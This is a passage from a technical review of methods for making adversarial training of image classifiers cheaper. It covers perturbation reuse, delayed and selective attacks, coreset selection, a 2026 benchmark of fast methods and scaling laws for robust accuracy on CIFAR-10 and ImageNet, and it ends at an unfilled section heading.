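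Early in training, the weights change too fast for old perturbations to stay useful, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards them every ten epochs. Example quality then drops and has to build up again. In the one-step version, the first examples after a reset use only about half the perturbation budget of 0.031, because that is all one step covers.

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet. Accuracy is in percent:

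| Training | Unaltered | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 87.49 | 47.07 | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.54 | 47.68 | 640 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.43 | 48.24 | 335 |
| ATTA, one step | 85.71 | 50.96 | 134 |
| ATTA, ten steps | 83.80 | 54.33 | 690 |

One-step ATTA was 15 times faster than PGD-10 training, but not all of the speedup comes from reusing perturbations. Ten-step ATTA takes as many attack steps per batch as PGD-10 but finished in a third of the time. ATTA ran for only 40 epochs, while the other methods used the settings recommended in their own papers. Going from ten steps to one accounts for the remaining factor of 5.1, close to the 5.5 expected from counting passes.

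The shorter schedule may also explain part of the higher accuracy, since it leaves less time for robust overfitting. With TRADES, one-step ATTA was no longer more accurate than PGD-10 (54.50% versus 56.6%).

Zheng and colleagues also ran a C&W attack, but it was too weak to be a useful check, since ten-step ATTA had 75.37% accuracy under it and 52.6% under PGD-100. Better but indirect evidence comes from You and Lee's tests, in which FGSM-PGI, which relies on the same kind of reuse, matched ten-step PGD training under AutoAttack.

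### Starting with unaltered images

Perturbations transfer between neighbouring epochs but not across a whole run. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and tested the finished model on adversarial examples made with its earlier weights. The model classified examples from the early epochs almost as accurately as unaltered images. The examples became much more effective around epoch 100, when the learning rate was first cut.

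Gupta and colleagues conclude that the early attacks are largely wasted. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because an example can help train an early model even if it no longer fools the final one. Delayed adversarial training tests the idea directly. It starts with ordinary training and switches to PGD-10 when the training loss levels off. The loss counts as level when the latest epoch's value is within a set percentage of the average over the preceding epochs. Example quality is therefore zero in the first phase and the same as in PGD training afterwards. The switch has to come before the learning rate falls, since later switches lowered both kinds of accuracy.

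On the WideResNet, the method cut training time from 14.7 to 7.8 hours. Ordinary training took 2.2 hours for the same 155 epochs, so these times imply a switch at about epoch 86. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 48.5% to 49.7%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 86.8% to 87.9%. In an accelerated test with roughly half as many epochs, training time fell from 9.5 to 6.8 hours and adversarial accuracy was almost 2% higher.

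The CIFAR-10 models' robust accuracy rose quickly after the switch, whereas the fine-tuned models of Ngnawé and colleagues usually collapsed after such an abrupt switch. The CIFAR-10 models had a high learning rate and many epochs left, which may have helped them adjust.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to less overfitting on irrelevant early examples. Training with PGD for fewer epochs may also have reduced robust overfitting. They checked the result with PGD-100, which left the delayed model 0.9 points ahead, and with attacks transferred from separately trained networks, which reduced accuracy much less than direct attacks did. Neither test is as demanding as AutoAttack, which could erase a lead of about a point, but the method would still save time.

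### Spending attack steps where they matter

BulletTrain attacks some images for longer than others. Hua and colleagues sort the images in each batch into three groups:

- outliers, which the model misclassifies even when unaltered;
- boundary examples, which it classifies correctly until the attack;
- robust examples, which it classifies correctly even under attack.

They first trained a small network on MNIST to check which groups of examples need attacking. With seven PGD steps for every image, robust accuracy was 90.6%. With no steps for the boundary examples, it never passed 40%. Skipping the attack on robust examples lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and skipping it on outliers did not lower it at all.

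BulletTrain sorts the images using the model's predictions on their unaltered versions, which avoids the attack that sorting would normally require. It treats misclassified images as outliers. It ranks the rest by the variance of their class probabilities, which is high when the model is confident, and treats the most confident ones as robust. It sets the size of this robust group using robust accuracy in recent batches, scaled down for caution.

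With TRADES on CIFAR-10, boundary examples got ten attack steps, robust examples two and outliers none. These groups averaged 28%, 54% and 18% of the images, so the average was 0.28 × 10 + 0.54 × 2 = 3.9 steps per image. Including the weight update, that makes 4.9 forward-backward passes instead of 11, a theoretical speedup of 2.3 times, and the measured speedup was 2.2 times. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.35%, compared with 56.61% for plain TRADES.

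This is better evidence for selection than a speedup alone, because Hua and colleagues also tried giving every image fewer steps. At a measured speedup of 3.0, two steps for every image gave 50.56%, while BulletTrain with three steps for boundary examples gave 55.93%. The robust and outlier examples are clearly of lower quality, but this seems to hurt the model only a little.

The result also held under PGD with 1,000 steps and five restarts, where the models with and without BulletTrain scored 54.41% and 54.49%. The result is therefore probably not due to a slow search, but this test is no substitute for AutoAttack. Models trained with geometry-aware reweighting, which also favours images near the boundary, withstood long PGD attacks but not AutoAttack. BulletTrain may avoid that failure because it changes only the number of attack steps, not each image's weight in the loss.

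### Training on a subset of the images

Coreset selection drops images altogether for several epochs at a time. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, look for a weighted subset whose total gradient is close to that of the full training set:

minimize ‖Σᵢ gᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼgⱼ‖

Here gᵢ is the weight gradient from the adversarial version of image i, the first sum covers every image, the second covers the subset, and γⱼ is the weight given to chosen image j. Suppose four images have gradients of (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which add up to (4, 2). Keeping only the first and third, each with a weight of 2, gives the same total and halves the work.

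Choosing the subset requires attacking every image once, so the method chooses a new subset only every few epochs. To save more computation, it selects whole batches and uses gradients from only the network's last layer. It still runs the full attack on each chosen image against the current network, so the quality of the examples doesn't suffer, but the choice of images becomes outdated. In one set of runs, choosing a new subset every epoch gave robust accuracies of 49.8% and 50.1% with two selection algorithms, compared with 49.0% and 48.9% when the subset changed every ten epochs.

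Using half of CIFAR-10 cut PGD training of a WideResNet from 2,713 minutes to 1,364, but lowered robust accuracy from 45.49% to about 42%. Halving the number of epochs while keeping all the images worked better, taking 1,024 minutes and raising robust accuracy to 48.86%. Adding selection to this shorter schedule reduced the time to 523 minutes with no loss of robust accuracy, though accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.5 points. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured robust accuracy with attacks similar to those used in training, so these results need confirmation from AutoAttack more than most.

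Researchers also disagree about which images to keep. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, keep those with a small average input gradient over training, which they regard as easy. With TRADES, they report up to 5% higher adversarial accuracy than other coreset methods. BulletTrain trains on every image but concentrates on those near the decision boundary. This seems to be the opposite policy, but the best images to attack hard aren't necessarily the best ones to keep when the rest are discarded.

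### Reusing calculations inside the attack

Spiking-PGD, the method in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, saves work between the steps of a single attack. Successive PGD steps change the image only slightly, so many layers compute nearly the same output again. Before each layer, the method measures how much the layer's input has changed since the previous step:

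‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖

If the change is below a threshold ρ, the layer reuses its stored output. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the first measured change was 1.2% in the first layer and 46.7% in the seventeenth. Three steps later, the changes were 0.7% and 12.0%. With a threshold of 10%, the network would therefore reuse the first layer's output from the start and keep recomputing the seventeenth's.

Reusing the stored output also stops the gradient from reaching the image, so the method manually passes the output's gradient back through the layer. The result is approximate because the stored output comes from a slightly different image.

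Adversarially trained networks showed smaller changes than ordinary ones. A constant threshold would therefore skip more and more work as the model becomes robust, which would lower example quality. A decaying threshold counteracts this:

ρ(t) = 0.1 · (e^(−λt/200) − e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

With λ = 2, the threshold falls from 0.1 at the start to 0.054 at epoch 50, 0.027 at epoch 100 and zero at epoch 200. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50, when the attack was reusing many outputs, and recovered as the threshold fell. The method's best robust accuracy nearly matched that of PGD training, and it used less than 30% as much computation.

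That percentage counts full-precision operations, not training time. A reused layer still needs its backward calculation, so most of the saving is in the forward pass, which is about half the arithmetic of an attack step. Training time would probably fall by much less than 70%. The training results also lack an AutoAttack test, which matters because much of the training uses examples made with approximate gradients.

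## One-step and multi-step training compared under equal conditions

The scores in the last two sections come from experiments that differ in much more than the training method. One-step ATTA, for example, ran for 40 epochs on a WideResNet, while You and Lee trained FGSM-PGI for 100 epochs on a ResNet-18. Public rankings have the same problem. Pan and Yao point out that RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard for robust models, ranks ResNets together with WideResNets and vision transformers. Its entries also differ in schedule and data augmentation, and the leading ones increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. A high rank may therefore reflect a larger network or more data rather than a better training method.

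Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, from April 2026, keeps these factors fixed. It covers 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training, all rewritten in one codebase. Every model trains for 100 epochs at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using only the original images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. The network is a ResNet-18 for both CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet. Batch size, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, random crops and flips, and label smoothing are the same for every method. Each method runs with three random seeds, and Pan and Yao report training time and memory as well as accuracy.

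### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives average accuracy in percent for 11 of the 21 entries. FGSM-RS-CS is FGSM-RS with a limit on how much the loss may change between epochs, and SSAT is an earlier one-step method. The last column gives the training time of PGD with weight averaging divided by that of each method.

| Method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Time (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaging | 54.17 | 50.49 | 7,027 | 1.0 |
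| NuAT | 54.63 | 50.10 | 2,937 | 2.4 |
| LIET | 55.97 | 49.99 | 2,605 | 2.7 |
| FGSM-PGI | 55.82 | 49.89 | 2,647 | 2.7 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 53.12 | 48.64 | 1,824 | 3.9 |
| GradAlign | 52.87 | 47.99 | 5,612 | 1.3 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07 | 47.77 | 1,941 | 3.6 |
| Free | 48.83 | 44.34 | 1,979 | 3.6 |
| PGD without averaging | 46.31 | 44.33 | 6,954 | 1.0 |
| FGSM-RS | 48.27 | 43.09 | 1,902 | 3.7 |
| SSAT | 51.46 | 38.33 | 2,121 | 3.3 |

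PGD with averaging is the most robust method under AutoAttack, but NuAT trails it by only 0.39 points, or 39 of the 10,000 test images, and takes 42% as long. The 0.11-point difference between NuAT and LIET is smaller than the variation between seeds, so the benchmark can't show which is more robust. FGSM-RS-CS scores another point and a half lower but is the fastest of all 21 entries. GradAlign and Free training are poor choices here because FGSM-RS-CS is both faster and more robust than either.

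The best methods also tend to succeed on the same images. Pan tested 16 healthy models on 500 validation images and compared which images each one classified correctly under AutoAttack. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.82, compared with 0.39 for a model that had collapsed. Much of this agreement arises because some images are harder to classify even without an attack, but it still suggests that the successful one-step methods reach much the same kind of robustness as PGD training.

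The choice of test attack changes the ranking. Under PGD-50, six one-step methods beat PGD with averaging by at least 0.4 points, and LIET beats it by 1.8. Under AutoAttack, all six score below PGD with averaging. SSAT's accuracy drops the most from PGD-50 to AutoAttack, by 13.1 points, compared with 3.7 for PGD with averaging and between 4.5 and 6.0 for the other fast methods in the table.

A newer method shows the same pattern. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives smaller perturbation budgets to images for which the model has little confidence in the correct class. The trained model reached 59.33% accuracy under PGD-50, five points above FGSM-PGI in the same experiments. That lead disappeared under AutoAttack, where the model reached 48.08%, half a point below FGSM-PGI.

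Pan and Yao have a stake in some of the results because they helped develop four of the benchmark's methods. One is LIET, which they developed with two colleagues and introduced in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025). All four rank among the benchmark's six most robust fast methods on CIFAR-10. Rewriting everyone's code doesn't remove the advantage developers have in knowing how to set up their own methods. But NuAT and FGSM-PGI, which come from other groups, do equally well, so the main finding that one-step training can come within about half a point of PGD doesn't depend on Pan and Yao's methods.

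### How much weight averaging matters

Under AutoAttack, PGD training is 6.2 points more robust with averaging than without it. Fifteen of the 19 fast methods are more robust than PGD without averaging (Free training by only 0.01 points), but none is more robust than PGD with it. LIET would seem to beat PGD training by 5.7 points if it were compared only with the version without averaging, but it loses by 0.5 points to the version with averaging. The gain from averaging is smaller on the harder datasets, at 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny ImageNet, but still larger than most differences between good methods.

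The paper states that every method uses weight averaging with a decay of 0.9995, yet it lists PGD training both with and without it. Judging by memory use, the PGD entry without averaging is probably the only exception. It used 1.30 GB on CIFAR-10, while PGD with averaging and plain FGSM both used 1.39 GB, and no other method used less than 1.39 GB. The two PGD entries differ by a similar amount on the other datasets. The difference is enough for one or two extra copies of the network's 11 million weights.

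The benchmark's design would allow such an exception, because each run loads a shared configuration file and then one for the specific method, according to Pan and Yao's project page. The page doesn't list the settings in either file, so the memory figures remain indirect evidence.

The gap of 6.2 points probably also overstates what averaging adds to a well-tuned PGD run. You and Lee measured 48.33% under AutoAttack for ten-step PGD on a ResNet-18, compared with 44.33% for the benchmark's version without averaging. Yu and colleagues' standard training had 48.23% at its best checkpoint and 42.88% at its last, and the benchmark's result is closer to the last. Robust overfitting is therefore a likely cause of the benchmark's lower result, even though the benchmark selects the best checkpoint.

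The learning-rate schedule may explain why selection doesn't help more. A gradual schedule reaches its lowest learning rates only near the end of training, when overfitting may already have begun. Weight averaging with a decay of 0.9995 covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs, and smooths out noise in the weights much as a lower learning rate does. The averaged model could therefore reach its best robustness earlier, before overfitting begins. If so, the fairer estimate of the gain over a good PGD run is about two points.

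Averaging and label smoothing don't help every method equally, even when applied consistently. Pan and Yao argue that neither gives any method an advantage because they apply both consistently. But plain FGSM training scores 37.28% under AutoAttack in the benchmark, although Wong and colleagues' version ended with no robustness to PGD. Pan, who retrained plain FGSM under the benchmark's protocol, says averaging rescued the benchmark's entry. Averaging can turn a useless plain FGSM model into a weak one, while it adds only a few points to a stable method.

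### What choosing the best checkpoint hides

After every epoch, the benchmark measures PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images (1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet) and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. This is a reasonable defence against robust overfitting, and it avoids using the test set to choose the model. But the published accuracy is then that of the best checkpoint, which can hide a later collapse. If a model reaches 45% at epoch 20 and collapses at epoch 21, the table can still show a moderately robust model, even though the other 80 epochs of training were useless.

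Collapses were common. The 11 collapsed runs that Pan examined were among the benchmark's 63 on CIFAR-10. The averaged weights survived most of these collapses, so the published table shows little sign of them. A small spread between seeds therefore doesn't prove that training was stable.

FGSM-RS results vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points for AutoAttack accuracy and 4.65 points for accuracy on unaltered images. Those figures would fit two runs with about 46% robust accuracy and 80% on unaltered images, and a third with about 37% and 72%. The third run would closely resemble plain FGSM training, which has 37% and 69%. It seems to have collapsed early, and the selection rule picked a partly trained model from before the collapse.

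The selection rule can also choose a model that has already collapsed. ELLE averages 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27. If two of its three runs scored about the same, they reached roughly 47% and the third reached 3%. The same calculation gives the third run 37% under PGD-50 and 47% under PGD-10, the attack used to select the model, so the collapse was not visible during selection.

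Pan documents a similar case in an experiment with the weight-reset method, where the selected checkpoint had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between the training attack and PGD had fallen to 0.055, which would have revealed the problem. Pan suggests multiplying the selection score by this cosine, which would have rejected the checkpoint.

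That would not have caught another failed run, in which the cosine was a healthy 0.854 and validation accuracy under PGD-10 was 59.2%, but test accuracy under PGD-50 was only 25.6%. Pan concludes that the model had memorized the validation distribution. But the two accuracies were measured with different attacks as well as different images, so part of the gap could come from PGD-10 being too weak. Running AutoAttack on the validation images would separate the two explanations.

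A simple remedy is to publish results for both the best and the last checkpoint, as Zhao and colleagues do. On CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack accuracy of the fast methods they tested differed by less than a percentage point between the two. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI fell from 17.00% at its best checkpoint to 14.86% at its last. MART, which trains on ten-step attacks, fell further, from 15.53% to 9.26%. Multi-step training can therefore also lose robustness late in training, and readers can't see these losses for either kind of training in a table that reports only the best checkpoints.

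### Results that do not carry over

Some methods rank similarly across datasets, but others are severe exceptions to Pan and Yao's conclusion that the rankings broadly hold. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over seeds. GAT is an earlier method from the group that developed NuAT. N-AAER combines N-FGSM with a penalty on examples whose loss falls when the attack should raise it.

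| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| GAT | 49.15 ± 0.15 | 22.06 ± 0.08 | 11.33 ± 0.06 |
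| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |
| N-AAER | 47.38 ± 0.18 | 22.74 ± 1.17 | 8.74 ± 11.65 |

(The last figure for N-AAER comes from Pan, who reprints the benchmark's released results. The benchmark paper leaves this method out of its Tiny ImageNet table.)

NuAT is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst of the 19 on CIFAR-100, seemingly because one of its settings doesn't transfer. The weight-reset method uses the same nuclear-norm penalty, and it reached only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with the penalty weight that works on CIFAR-10. Lowering that weight from 4 to 1.25 and strengthening the method's other penalty raised the result to 27.15%, slightly above PGD with averaging. NuAT might recover in the same way, but finding the right weight takes extra training runs, and the benchmark's times don't include any search for settings.

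LIET carries over best to Tiny ImageNet, where it matches PGD with averaging to within the variation between seeds and trains 2.5 times faster. FGSM-PGI is nearly as robust, but its memory use rises to 18.57 GB, four times LIET's 4.61 GB. GradAlign no longer saves time, since it takes 35,944 seconds compared with PGD's 28,573, and it is two points less robust.

The ranking of methods can also change with the shared training recipe. Zhao and colleagues tested many of the same methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, again under identical settings. They trained for 110 epochs, cut the learning rate only at epochs 100 and 105, and list neither weight averaging nor heavy label smoothing among the shared settings. FGSM-RS and Free training scored within 0.3 points of their benchmark results. N-FGSM scored 44.54%, 3.2 points below its benchmark result, and GradAlign scored 43.92%, 4.1 points below.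 GradAlign finished just behind Free training, but it leads by almost four points in the benchmark. FGSM-PGI did well in both comparisons.

### What small networks and three seeds leave untested

An occasional collapse is easy to miss with three seeds. A method that collapses in 20% of runs has a 51% chance of completing three runs without a collapse.

The benchmark also uses a single perturbation budget and two closely related small networks, on images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. One-step methods are more likely to fail at larger budgets, and their settings often don't transfer to wider networks. Their accuracy also depends on the kind of image. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, AAER had a higher AutoAttack accuracy than N-FGSM on ImageNet-100 (17.18% against 15.52%), but fell to 1.89% on the tissue images of PathMNIST.

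The methods are compared over the same number of epochs, not the same amount of computation. LIET could train the same network for about 270 epochs in the time PGD takes for 100, or train a considerably wider network for 100. The longer run would leave more time for both kinds of overfitting. The wider network is the more promising use of the saved time, but the benchmark doesn't allow that comparison because it fixes the architecture.

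## Dividing a large compute budget between attack, model and data

Using less compute on the attack leaves more for a larger network, more images or longer training. This choice matters most in record-setting runs, which train networks with hundreds of millions of weights on hundreds of millions of computer-generated images.

### The cost of a training run

The cost is roughly a product of three factors:

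cost = F × D × (2K + 7)

F is the compute needed for a forward pass on one image, which grows with the size of the network. D is the number of images the network sees, counting repeats, and K is the number of attack steps. The last factor follows from Bartoldson and colleagues' count for TRADES, measured in forward passes. Each attack step counts as two, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass that computes the input gradient. The other seven are one pass on the unaltered image to set up the attack, two to compute the TRADES loss, and a backward pass through those two, which counts as four. With ten attack steps the total is 27, compared with 3 for ordinary training, so each image takes nine times as much compute.

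More data and longer training both increase D, and both use the same compute per image. They differ only in whether the network trains on new images or repeats old ones.

Halving K from 10 to 5 lowers the last factor from 27 to 17. With the same compute, a network that sees 100 million images with ten-step attacks could therefore see about 159 million (100 million × 27/17) with five-step attacks. Alternatively, it could have 59% more weights and still see 100 million images. Either change is worthwhile only if the extra images or weights add more robustness than the weaker attack takes away.

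### Accuracy as a power of compute

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets with 36 to 266 million weights on CIFAR-10. Each run used 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps, either standard adversarial training or TRADES, and either 100 epochs without weight averaging or 400 with it. Some runs also included a million generated images.

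They first trained a separate statistical model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from these choices. Its three most useful inputs were whether generated images were used, the loss function and the number of weights. The number of attack steps ranked lower. This ranking reflects how well each choice predicts accuracy across one collection of runs, so it doesn't measure how much an extra attack step would change accuracy.

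For their scaling law, they divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the most robust model in each, and fitted

accuracy = C × FLOPs^α

where FLOPs is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The fitted α was 0.01, so ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023. A model at 60% would rise to 61.4%, and reaching 66% would take about 14,000 times the compute. Attack steps enter this law only through the total, so it treats an operation spent on the attack the same as one spent on a larger network.

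Details of the training recipe mattered more than compute. Debenedetti and colleagues repeated a published setup but reached only 59.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the original 63.58%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. By their scaling law, closing that gap through compute alone would take nearly 400 times as much compute.

### A law for model size, data and image quality

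Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a law with separate terms for the network and the data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and the networks saw almost every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. The measure of quality was FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. Their main formula for the test loss is

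L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. For perfect images (FID = 0), the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. For the best generator, with an FID of 1.65, the formula gives B = 7.5 and E = 0.56. Every run used ten attack steps, so the law has no term for the attack.

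Because α and β are nearly equal, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. If compute quadruples, each should roughly double. But for the generator with the worst images, a simpler fit suggested putting most extra compute into the network.

The previous record-holder had 267 million weights and processed about 100 million images during training. By the fitted law, that network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% fewer training FLOPs. At the same compute as the old record, a network with 79 million weights could process about 340 million images, and it reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record-holder. Their largest run, with 366 million weights and 500 million images, reached 73.71% and used about seven times the compute of the old record. Halving the network from its optimal size raises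 training compute by only about 10%, so trainers can go smaller still if they want a model that takes less compute to run.

The law can also be used to compare attack steps with other uses of compute. The table applies it to the earlier example, using images from the best generator and Bartoldson and colleagues' conversion from loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. All three runs use the same amount of compute.

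| Attack steps | Weights | Images seen | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 million | 100 million | 69.5% |
| 5 | 100 million | 159 million | 70.3% |
| 5 | 159 million | 100 million | 70.1% |

*Calculated from the fitted law, which assumes ten-step attacks. The five-step rows leave out any harm from the weaker attack.*

Halving the attack steps therefore helps only if the weaker attack loses less than about 0.8 points. With one-step attacks, the same budget would cover 300 million images, and the limit would rise to about 1.8 points. The best one-step methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark trailed PGD by only about half a point on CIFAR-10, which is within that limit. But those results come from small networks and the original images, and the settings of one-step methods often fail on WideResNets. Neither scaling study measured this tradeoff directly at large scale.

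### The forecast and the current CIFAR-10 record

E = 0.48 corresponds to a predicted ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people on attacked images. The predicted ceiling is about 84% with images from their best generator, and about 87% with perfect images under a more complex formula that they also fitted. They estimate that, even with unlimited perfect data, reaching human accuracy would take 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors.

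Within practical budgets, the law implies that increasing compute tenfold from the old record's budget adds about three points of accuracy. That is twice the gain implied by Debenedetti and colleagues' law. Their runs used at most a million generated images, so larger budgets went into bigger networks and more passes over the same data. This probably explains much of the difference.

The highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that has held up appears to be 74.97%, from Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into small patches and learns how they relate. The RobustBench leaderboard still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% first, but the 98 CIFAR-10 models it lists in this category were all published by 2024, according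 to *VanillaBench* (2026). RobustBench also lists MeanSparse, a modified version of the 73.71% network, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced that to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy.

Wu, Song and colleagues' results also show the effects of model size and training length separately. ViT-L is the larger network, and the relative compute is estimated from the training speeds they report.

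| Network | Epochs | Relative compute | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2,000 | 1 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B | 6,000 | 3.0 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L | 2,000 | 3.3 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L | 10,000 | 16 | 74.97% |

Tripling the training length helped slightly more than using a larger network that required similar compute, and doing both helped most. All the runs used ten-step attacks, so the results don't show how many steps are needed.

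The record run saw 500 million images, at 50,000 per epoch, the same number as Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run. It used roughly a third more compute, which by their law should add about a third of a point, but it gained 1.3 points. The law describes WideResNets, and a better architecture can reasonably beat it by a point. The new record is therefore compatible with slow growth, but it is 15 points below the predicted ceiling, too far to show whether that ceiling exists.

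Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have also improved robustness by guiding the classifier's training directly. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) trains the classifier so that its internal activations on an attacked image match those of a frozen diffusion model on a slightly noisy version of the original. With a million generated images, a WideResNet trained this way for 400 epochs reached 64.09% accuracy under AutoAttack. The usual recipe reached 63.35% in 400 epochs and 63.96% in 800, so matching activations helped about as much as doubling the training length. With a ViT-B and 50 million images, it raised accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%.

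### AdvXL: weak pretraining, strong fine-tuning

AdvXL, from Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), divides the budget over time. It trains for a long time on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with stronger ones. The default settings for ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is 4/255, are:

| Stage | Image size | Attack | Step size |
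|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 112 × 112 | PGD-1 | 4/255 |
| Fine-tuning | 224 × 224 | PGD-3 | 4/255 |

Smaller images save computation because a ViT has fewer patches to process. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a full-sized image has 196 patches and an image with half the width and height has 49, so each pass takes about a quarter as much computation. Starting with PGD-1 instead of PGD-3 also halves the number of forward and backward passes.

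Wang, Li and colleagues tested both ways of saving computation on a ViT-B, measuring accuracy under PGD-20. Pretraining on 112-pixel images instead of full-sized ones lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Randomly hiding 75% of the patches saves the same amount of computation but gave an accuracy of only 46.5%.

Attack strength in pretraining made almost no difference. One, two and three steps led to final accuracies of 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%. It mattered more in fine-tuning, where the same numbers of steps gave 50.6%, 52.3% and 52.5%. This is some of the clearest evidence that training can start with poor adversarial examples without making the final model less accurate. The results don't show that weak early attacks improve robustness, since three-step pretraining did equally well. Without fine-tuning, the model trained on small images reached only 39.3%.

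The saved compute allowed training on far more data. The largest model, a ViT-g with a billion weights, trained on 5.12 billion image views from DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. Because the pictures have no class labels, the model learned to match each one to its caption, as encoded by a frozen language network, and the attacks were designed to break that match. Pretraining used two-step attacks on 84-pixel images. Training then continued with three-step attacks on 38.4 million images at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Pretraining took about nine tenths of the computation, based on a count of image patches and passes through the network.

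The ViT-g classified 71.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the previous best model, which had used about a twelfth of the compute. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full resolution and strong attacks throughout would have taken 20 times as much compute as their run. The ViT-g was also more robust than earlier models to types of perturbation it had not trained on.

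Their smaller runs suggest that the network and the data have to grow together, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' law. On ImageNet's standard 1.3 million images, moving from a ViT-L to the larger ViT-H more than tripled the compute and raised PGD-20 accuracy by 0.2 points. With the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K and a longer schedule, the same change raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Variety also helped by itself, since adding ImageNet-21K to a ViT-L's training data raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1% without increasing the number of images the model saw.

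*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has since reported 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, after training with generated images. If that figure is for the usual perturbation budget of 4/255, it is the current record, but the lead over AdvXL is small, equal to 27 of the 5,000 images in AdvXL's test. The loss also oscillated during training, which led to overfitting, so generated data doesn't eliminate overfitting at this scale.

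### Why a few attack steps are enough on ImageNet

Training on ImageNet often uses two or three attack steps, while CIFAR-10 recipes use ten. ImageNet's smaller perturbation budget accounts for much of the difference. Starting from the unaltered image, one step of 4/255 reaches the edge of that budget, which leaves the other two steps of PGD-3 to correct the direction. The usual CIFAR-10 attack needs four steps of 2/255 to reach the edge of its budget of 8/255.

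As with FGSM, a smaller perturbation budget also reduces the error of each step's linear approximation, so the attack can recompute the gradient fewer times. AdvXL's fine-tuning results fit this explanation, since the second step added 1.7 points and the third only 0.2. But Wang, Li and colleagues measured these gains with PGD-20, and AutoAttack might show a larger difference.

Trainers can save more compute by starting from a model that others have pretrained without attacks. Singh, Croce and Hein did this in 2023 with ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with about 200 million weights. In Wang, Li and colleagues' comparison, their model was trained with three attack steps and reached 57.7% under AutoAttack. Another group's ConvNeXt-L, without the pretrained start, reached 58.5% but used three times as much adversarial training compute. These figures exclude the compute used for the original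 pretraining. In the same comparison, a ViT-B trained with two attack steps reached 53.5%, while networks of similar size trained with three steps reached about 56%. Those networks had different architectures, so the missing step may not explain the gap.

### Do synthetic images inflate the scores?

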